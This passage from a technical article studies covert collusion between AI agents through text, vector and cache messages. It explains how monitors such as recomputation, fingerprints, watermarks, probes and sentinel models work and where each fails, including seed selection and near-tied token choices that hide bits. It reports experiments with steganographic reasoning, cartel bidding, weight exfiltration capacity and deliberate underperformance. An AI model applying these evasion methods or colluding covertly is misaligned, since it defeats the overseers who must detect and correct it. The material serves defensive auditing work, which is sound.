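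Fingerprints don't show how the server chose the tokens. It could write any text, run the correct model over it and report matching fingerprints. The token comparison checks how the tokens were chosen, although sparse changes can be hard to detect. In one test, the software picked at random between the model's two most likely options for 1% of tokens. The average token score didn't reveal this with Qwen3-30B-A3B and a mixture of processor types, so Karvonen and colleagues had to give more weight to rare large deviations. A sender could convey up to 0.08 bits per token, or 24 bits in a 300-token report, by altering 1% of tokens and encoding the message in their positions.

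Fingerprints are also a weak defence against a faint signal spread over a whole vector. If the monitor compares 32 numbers instead of 4,096, the Gaussian example allows about 144 hidden bits instead of 13, even if the sender doesn't know the projection. In the published scheme both sides know it, so a sender could put its signal in the 4,064 directions that don't affect the fingerprint. A platform looking for hidden content should compute the fingerprint itself from the vector in transit, using a projection it chooses after the vector is sent.

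Two other methods check where a cache came from without running the model again. One, from *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026), attaches a code computed from the cache and a secret key, which no longer matches if anyone changes the cache. The system accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered after the handoff. It can't detect changes the sender makes before the code is computed.

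*KVMARK* puts a watermark into the cache. The sender adds a small positive or negative amount to 16 of the 128 numbers in each key and value, and a secret key determines which numbers and which signs. The monitor measures how well the received cache matches the expected pattern. The pass mark was 0.01. Genuine caches scored at least 0.291, and caches checked with a wrong secret key scored at most about 0.01. When the secret key also depended on the question, the monitor rejected 499 of 500 caches replayed from another question. The watermark can also reveal an agent that ignores its input, because the marks of earlier agents are then missing.

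The monitor still found the watermark in every cache altered by added noise, which the paper reports as 100% detection, so these caches would have passed. In one case the noise cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 92.4% to zero but lowered the score only from 0.307 to 0.291. Comparing each layer with the unaltered cache identified all 17 altered layers, but a monitor has an unaltered copy only if it recomputes the cache. A faint hidden message would change the score even less than the noise did.

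The watermark is evidence of how much a cache can hide. Nine statistical tests located its positions little better than chance, and the agents' accuracy didn't measurably change. Quantising the cache to 8 bits left the pattern almost intact, lowering the score only from 0.307 to 0.296.

| Check | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token replay with the seed | Altered tokens, a wrong seed or temperature | Choices between near-tied tokens |
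| Vector recomputation | Changes larger than the tolerance | Signals within the tolerance |
| Activation fingerprint | A different or more coarsely rounded model | The way tokens were chosen, changes outside the projection |
| Keyed code | Any change after the sender signs | Any change before the sender signs |
| Cache watermark | Forged or replayed caches, discarded input | Added signals that leave the mark readable |

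### Hidden content that the model produces itself

Recomputation shows whether a message is the one the model should have produced, so it can't detect hidden content that is part of the model's normal output. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, their method doesn't protect against weight theft if the model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

Suppose training has taught the first agent to write "delivery in nine days" to make the second agent favour a supplier, and "delivery within nine days" otherwise. The monitor's copy has the same weights, so it produces the same wording from the same input and seed, and the message passes the check. An exact match between two vectors doesn't rule out a hidden signal either.

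Two experiments in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) illustrate the difference. In one, a program encoded parts of a model's written reasoning with a simple letter cipher after the model had finished. In the other, the researchers trained a model to write its reasoning in cipher. Recomputation would expose the first cipher, because the original model would return plain text, but not the second, because the trained model would produce the cipher again.

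An honest run depends only on the weights, the input and the seed, so the hidden content can only reflect those. Recomputation doesn't limit how many bits about a confidential input the model can convey, but a cap on the number of possible messages still does.

### Logs, spot checks and missing weights

The monitor needs a trustworthy record of every input, message and seed. If the sender writes the log, it can record a message that would pass the check and send a different one. In the purchasing example, the platform keeps the log. It should also draw the seeds, because a sender that could try 1,024 seeds and pick one could hide up to 10 bits per message without causing a mismatch. The monitor must also run on a machine that the sender can't influence.

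Checking a token message takes less time than writing it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, reading a finished text is 3 to 5 times as fast as generating it, although the monitor also has to read the input again. Checking a cache that the sender computed by reading documents saves no time, because the monitor has to repeat the same work. Waiting for the result also removes much of the vector message's speed advantage, but if the receiver doesn't wait, the monitor can only discover a hidden message after the receiver has acted on it.

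Checking a random sample of messages takes less computation than checking them all. If 1% of messages hide something, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, provided that the sender can't predict which messages the monitor will pick. This works well against weight theft, which takes a very large number of messages. But a purchasing agent may need only one message to secretly name a supplier, and if the platform checks 5% of messages, that message has a 95% chance of going unchecked. The platform should therefore check every message that can trigger an order.

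The monitor must also know exactly how the software draws tokens. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would enlarge the acceptable sets. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested their methods with speculative decoding.

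The hardest requirement to meet is access to the weights. A company that rents a closed model can't recompute the model's messages, so it has to rely on the developer to do it. Cryptographic proofs could eventually help, because they let an outsider verify a computation without seeing the weights. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model into 163 parts and proved five of them. Producing the proof took 21 minutes and checking it took 46 seconds. But a single false part in the middle of the run had only a 1.9% chance of being among the five. The proof also applies to a version of the model converted to simpler arithmetic, so the platform would have to use that version to generate its messages.

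## Testing for collusion as well as for capacity

Whether a cap on hidden information prevents harm depends on how much information the agents need to pass each other. Some kinds of collusion need only one bit and others need none, so an auditor has to test what agents do with their messages as well as count the bits.

### How many bits collusion takes

If two bidders take turns winning auctions, one can tell the other whose turn it is with 1 bit. Naming one of 100 prices takes 7 bits (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64, rounded up). A strong encryption key typically has 256 bits, and a terabyte of model weights has 8 trillion.

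Suppose the first agent sends 1,000 messages, each chosen from a codebook of 65,536 entries, so each can carry at most 16 bits. Each message has to name one of eight suppliers, which takes 3 bits and leaves 13 for hidden content.

| Hidden content | Bits | Messages needed | Effect of the cap over 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is to win | 1 | 1 | None |
| One of 100 prices | 7 | 1 | None |
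| An encryption key | 256 | 20 | Delays it |
| A terabyte of weights | 8 trillion | 615 billion | Stops it |

At 1,000 messages a day, stealing the weights would take about 1.7 million years. With 300-token reports that hide 200 bits each, it would take 40 billion messages. With full-precision caches of 1,000 positions, it would take about 7,600 messages, if the sender could set every number and the receiver could store them all.

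The cap doesn't prevent a bidding ring. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a procurement platform on which agents from competing suppliers secretly agree who wins each round and at what price. With eight suppliers and 100 prices, specifying the winner and the price takes 9.64 bits per round, well within the 13 that remain. A tighter cap would only make the ring spread its agreement over more messages. The agents may also have channels that the cap doesn't cover. For example, an agent that can choose among 16 moments to send its message can convey 4 more bits through the timing.

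### Coordination without messages

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports one-round games that independent copies of a model played without communicating. The option labels were rotated to rule out a preference for a particular position. In one game, both copies chose option A and received 3 and 2 points. They would have averaged 1.2 points each in the game's mixed equilibrium, where each player randomises so that the other can't gain by changing strategy. These payoffs fit a game in which the players score only if they choose alike, which the randomising players would do 48% of the time.

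Different models can also coordinate if one option stands out to all of them. Economists call such an option a focal point, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the idea to study when models converge without communicating. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) points out that agents could settle on a code for hidden messages this way, without negotiating one.

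A shared situation can have the same effect as shared training. If every supplier's agent sees the same public cost index and raises its price when the index rises, prices move together without any agent sending a message. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, cite an experiment in which pricing agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. They themselves define collusion as requiring communication, which can include watching what other agents did earlier. They call the behaviour coordination if there is no communication, though the buyer pays too much in either case.

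A cap on messages, however tight, doesn't affect this kind of coordination. An auditor can measure it by running the agents with the channel blocked. If prices stay just as high, the messages weren't what kept them high.

### A simulated cartel that communicates through vectors

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built such comparisons into a simulated auction. An auctioneer announces an item and a base price, the bidding agents choose among possible bids, and the highest bid wins. Some bidders belong to a cartel that tries to keep bids low. A cartel member can pass its partner a vector, which the partner's model reads along with its ordinary input. The public record shows only the bids and public messages.

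The researchers ran each auction under six matched conditions:

| Condition | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Independent | No cartel goal and no vector |
| Neutral | An ordinary vector with no collusive content |
| Text collusion | The cartel's goal appears in public text, and the vector is ordinary |
| Vector collusion | The vector carries a code that encourages low bids |
| Replacement | The partner's ordinary vector replaces the code |
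| Blocked | The cartel's goal remains, but the code doesn't arrive |

The next table compares vector collusion with independent bidding. A low bid is a cartel member's bid no more than 5 credits above the base price. The last column gives the monitor's AUC.

| Model | Change in revenue | Change in share of low bids | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −11.8 credits | +61.5 points | 1.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | −11.1 credits | +62.5 points | 0.988 |
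| Qwen3-0.6B | −12.4 credits | +56.2 points | 0.990 |
| Vicuna-7B | −0.6 credits | +16.7 points | 0.994 |

Collusion hardly affected revenue with Vicuna, yet the monitor detected it as reliably as with the other models. A high detection score is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a channel does. The comparison with independent bidders also changes two things at once, because they have neither the code nor the cartel's goal. Isolating the effect of the vector would require comparing vector collusion with the blocked condition.

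The monitor applies three tests in order. It first measures how far a vector lies from ordinary vectors in the same context. It then compares the receiver's bid probabilities p with the probabilities q from a matched control, preferably the blocked condition:

score = max(0, average bid under q − average bid under p) + 5 × D(p‖q)

If the vector lowers the average bid from 60 credits to 50 and the divergence is 0.2 nats, the score is 10 + 1 = 11. The last test uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector by a few active features, to look for features that are rarely or never active in ordinary vectors. The researchers set every threshold so that 95% of ordinary cases fall below it. They fitted the first and third tests without examples of collusion.

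The mean AUC was 0.993 when sender and receiver came from the same model family. For pairs from different families, it was 0.854 over 36 combinations of models and translation methods. No single test averaged more than 0.814 within families or 0.734 across them.

These averages count text collusion and vector collusion together, so they don't show how well the monitor detects hidden vectors. A further test with Qwen3-0.6B, in auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, counted only vector collusion and gave scores of 0.917 to 1.000, though each score rests on only 2 to 12 groups of four matched cases. Comparing bids with the matched control was enough for a perfect score at every auction size. The check for unusual vectors scored only 0.500 to 0.667 by itself. One likely reason is that the blocked cases contain the same unusual vector, although it never reaches the receiver.

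So the monitor succeeded mainly by checking how the vector changed the bids, which required a matched control for each case it judged. A platform can produce one if it can rerun the receiver with the message blocked, which it can't do for an agent that another company hosts.

The attack was also easier to detect and more effective than a real one might be. Kaur and colleagues optimised one fixed code in advance to make the lowest bid more likely. They also told the receiver that a private vector would follow and that it should infer the strategic intent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents would develop such a code or respond to one unprompted.

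A fixed code that means "bid low" conveys at most 1 bit, so a 16-bit cap wouldn't block it. A codebook built from honest vectors might still disrupt the code by replacing it with an ordinary entry, but a cartel that knew the codebook could look for an entry with the same effect. The experiment didn't include a quantiser, so it tested neither possibility.

The researchers also tried to stop the cartel. Instructing selected cartel members to act independently cut low bids by 2 percentage points, while a general instruction to all agents cut them by 29.5. Rerunning every cartel member under neutral conditions cut them by 47.3 points. This necessarily restored the neutral bids exactly, because the same reruns defined the target. Each setting used one random seed and two items, so the differences are rough.

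### Dishonest agents on text and cache channels

Brito and Baquero compared text and cache channels on the same tasks when one agent was dishonest. Several specialists each held part of the evidence for a question, and a coordinator had to answer it from their messages. The specialists sent only short texts in one version and added their full caches in the other, about 279 megabytes (2.2 billion bits) per question. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B gave exactly the right answer across 65 questions.

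| What one specialist did | Cache channel | Text channel |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved honestly | 32.3% | 23.1% |
| Argued for a chosen wrong answer | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| Replaced part of its cache with random numbers | 0% | 29.2% |
| Multiplied part of its cache by eight | 0% | 30.8% |
| Reversed the signs in part of its cache | 35.4% | 27.7% |

In the text channel, the dishonest specialist corrupted its message to a roughly similar degree. All four text scores under attack are higher than the honest score, so these attacks did no measurable harm. With 65 questions, each score has a standard error of five to six points, so the two drops to zero are far too large to be chance.

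The specialist that argued for a wrong answer is the most relevant to collusion, because it steered the decision towards that answer instead of just disrupting it. On the cache channel, the coordinator gave the wrong answer this specialist had argued for on 27 of the 65 questions. Adding a checker that read only the specialists' short texts reduced accuracy to 20.0%. The checker rejected 33 of the 65 dishonest messages, but also 89 of the 188 honest ones.

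Tests with two dishonest specialists working together covered only 16 questions. Accuracy was 25.0%, compared with 37.5% when everyone was honest, and the coordinator gave the colluders' answer five times. The pair did not clearly do more damage than a single dishonest specialist, but the sample is too small to say much about collusion.

### Comparing what the receiver and an auditor can use

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* proposes giving the same message to two receivers, rather than different messages to one receiver as Kaur and colleagues did. One receiver is the agent under suspicion, and the other is a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any secret code. If the message hides something useful, the suspected agent should gain more from it than the sentinel does.

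The auditor first chooses a task and a way of scoring it, such as the share of correct answers. Let U be the best score an agent can reach. The steganographic gap is

gap = [U(receiver, with message) − U(receiver, without)] − [U(sentinel, with message) − U(sentinel, without)]

Suppose the task is to say which of two suppliers the first agent secretly prefers. The message raises the ordering agent's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 55%. The gap is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points. Dividing by the receiver's 40-point gain gives a normalised gap of 0.875, so the sentinel can't use 87.5% of what the receiver can.

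This measure depends on how useful the hidden content is, not how long it is. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if it decides an order, while 200 hidden bits produce none if nobody acts on them. The auditor doesn't need to know how honest messages are distributed, so the method can detect even a perfectly secure scheme, as long as the receiver acts on the hidden content during the test.

The researchers tested the measure on models that wrote reasoning for their own later use. In one test, models had to keep track of a series of coin flips, and some had been trained to use code words for heads and tails. The normalised gap was close to zero when the receiver and sentinel were the same model. It rose to 0.92 when the receiver was the model with the most code words and the sentinel had none, but was 0.29 when the sentinel had half of them. Letting a sentinel reason for longer also narrowed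 the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

The result depends on the choice of task. In another test, the researchers put the words of a text into a simple cipher but left its numbers readable. The gap was near zero for mathematics questions, which could be answered from the numbers alone, but large for detecting the model's remarks that it was being tested. An auditor of the purchasing agents would need separate tasks for supplier preferences, confidential prices and anything else the agents might hide.

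A weak sentinel can raise a false alarm because it understands less than the receiver. Comparing several sentinels helps to show whether they lack the ability or the code. The receiver could also hide a gap between itself and the sentinels by performing badly on purpose. A test that ends today will miss a message that tells the ordering agent to favour supplier B next month.

A zero gap doesn't prove that a message is harmless either. In a simulated loan office, the researchers trained a model to summarise applications and then decide on them. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted, and the training penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one. An untrained model could predict the decision from the summary just as well,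 with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap even though the decisions were biased.

All these tests used text. For vectors, the sentinel must be able to read the same format as the receiver, so a copy of the receiver saved before the agents trained together would be a natural choice.

### How collusion can arise in training

In the loan experiment, training rewarded a result and penalised stating the reason for it. Motwani and colleagues use a simple model to explain why such training can favour secrecy. In their model, an agent's reward has two parts, one for its main goal and one for following the rules. Suppose honest work earns 8 points, collusion earns 10, and getting caught loses the agent 5. Open collusion is then worth 5 points, honest work 8 and secret collusion 10. Training that raises the total reward pushes towards secret collusion, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

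Experiments with text support this argument. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), researchers rewarded models for correct answers and penalised strings of text that would normally carry the information needed to reach those answers. The models learned to encode their reasoning in other terms without being prompted to. This shows a model hiding information from a monitor for its own use, but it doesn't show two agents colluding.

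*Steganography in Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that models colluded through hidden messages as an indirect result of optimisation pressure. The researchers used two methods, one that changed the models' weights and one that worked through the text in their context. Some of the messages withstood both monitoring and paraphrasing. Both methods were designed to elicit this collusion reliably, so the experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it would in ordinary training.

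*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some pairs of current agents improvised covert signals during use, although nobody had given them a code and their instructions forbade disclosure.

Agents that train together through a vector channel are under the same pressure, and their messages don't have to read like normal text. So an auditor should not treat the lack of an instruction to collude as evidence of safety.

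### Detecting collusion from behaviour

A platform that hosts agents from several companies usually can't see inside their models, so Ghanem proposes a detector that uses only messages, tool calls and their timing. One test checks whether messages predict outcomes, such as whether certain wording tends to precede a win for a particular supplier. Another shuffles the agents' identities many times and checks whether the real arrangement stands out from the shuffled ones. The detector combines five such signals, and its alarm threshold is set on honest sessions so that at most 1% or 0.1% of them trigger a false alarm.

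According to the theory behind the detector, no such method can beat chance below a certain rate of hidden bits. Ghanem plans to measure that limit for tool-using agents with persistent memory, against an adversary that keeps changing its code. Until then, the paper's figures are placeholders. Ghanem also acknowledges that current methods would largely miss a message spread over several sessions.

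If the sender and receiver share a random key that decides which wording stands for which supplier, the wording no longer predicts the receiver's decision for anyone without the key. But that decision must still depend on the sender's secret, or the collusion achieves nothing. A platform that controls what the sender sees can test for this by giving the sender one of two secrets at random, keeping everything else the same, and recording the receiver's decisions. If the receiver orders from supplier B in 60% of cases with one secret and 50% with the other, about 390 runs with each secret give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the shares are 90% and 50%, about 20 runs with each are enough.

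### Detecting collusion inside the models

If the platform hosts the models itself, it can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees in which some agents secretly worked together, then tested them on other tasks, including a card game in which a player signalled to a partner through ordinary table talk. On each of four models, the best probing method reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 collusive runs even after seeing examples.

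The probes transferred only partly to collusion that nobody had asked for. In one set of simulations by other researchers, only 2 of 229 collusive episodes contained an open mention of the coordination, so a monitor looking for open agreements would have missed nearly all of them.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) explains why the high scores may be misleading. In earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. The published type of probe couldn't distinguish these agents from colluders (AUC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers as honest examples reached 1.00, but only 0.61 after the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' context.

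They then gave agents the same instruction, let them choose whether to join, and trained a probe on those choices. It scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, so the agents' internal states contain some trace of the decision. But the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with the instruction present.

Two other shortcuts can inflate results. A rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option reached an AUC of 0.990 after the committee had voted, but detected nothing before the vote. Four surface features, including message length and the agent's place in the speaking order, separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUC of 0.883.

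These findings are also relevant to Kaur and colleagues' auction, whose controls include agents that have the cartel's goal but don't receive the code. A stricter test would add receivers that get both the code and the instruction but decide to bid honestly.

### A checklist for comparing channels

The table compares a 300-token report, a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers, and the same vector quantised with a 65,536-entry codebook. The hidden capacities are estimates for the first round of planning, and the auditor should replace them with measurements.

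| | Text | Full-precision vector | Quantised vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ceiling | 5,091 bits | 65,536 bits | 16 bits |
| Hidden capacity to assume at first | 200 bits | About 4,900 bits if a model reads the vector, up to the ceiling if a program does | 13 bits alongside 3 bits of ordinary content |
| Neutral replacement | A report on the same offers by an agent without the secret | That agent's vector | That agent's vector after the same quantiser |
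| Sentinel | A similar model without the key or the agents' history | The receiver from before joint training | The same earlier receiver, with the same codebook |

1. List the harms to prevent and the bits each one needs, then compare them with what each channel could hide over the whole log.
2. Use the same agents, tasks and secrets for all three channels, and change only the message format. If the agents need training to use a format, give each pair the same amount.
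3. Run the agents with the channel blocked, to measure how well they coordinate without messages.
4. Swap in neutral messages, and check whether the harmful behaviour stops.
5. Vary the sender's secret at random while keeping the honest content fixed, and measure whether the receiver's decisions change.
6. Give the same messages to several sentinels, and compare their gains with the receiver's on each task that matters.
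7. For the quantised channel, include a sender that knows the quantiser and has adapted to it.
8. Include agents that receive an instruction to collude and refuse it, agents that coordinate honestly, and agents whose training has given them a collusive goal that appears in no prompt.
9. Score the detector before the outcome is known, and count failed attempts at collusion as well as successful ones.
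10. Report text collusion and vector collusion separately.
11. Set the alarm threshold anew for each channel, and report the share of attempts caught at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. With 1,900 honest cases, a 1% rate allows 19 false alarms, but a 0.1% rate allows only one, so the stricter figure needs several thousand cases.
12. Record how well the agents do their ordinary work on each channel, because a quantiser that ruins the report on offer B will also appear to prevent collusion.
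13. Repeat the tests whenever the agents, the codebook or the training changes.
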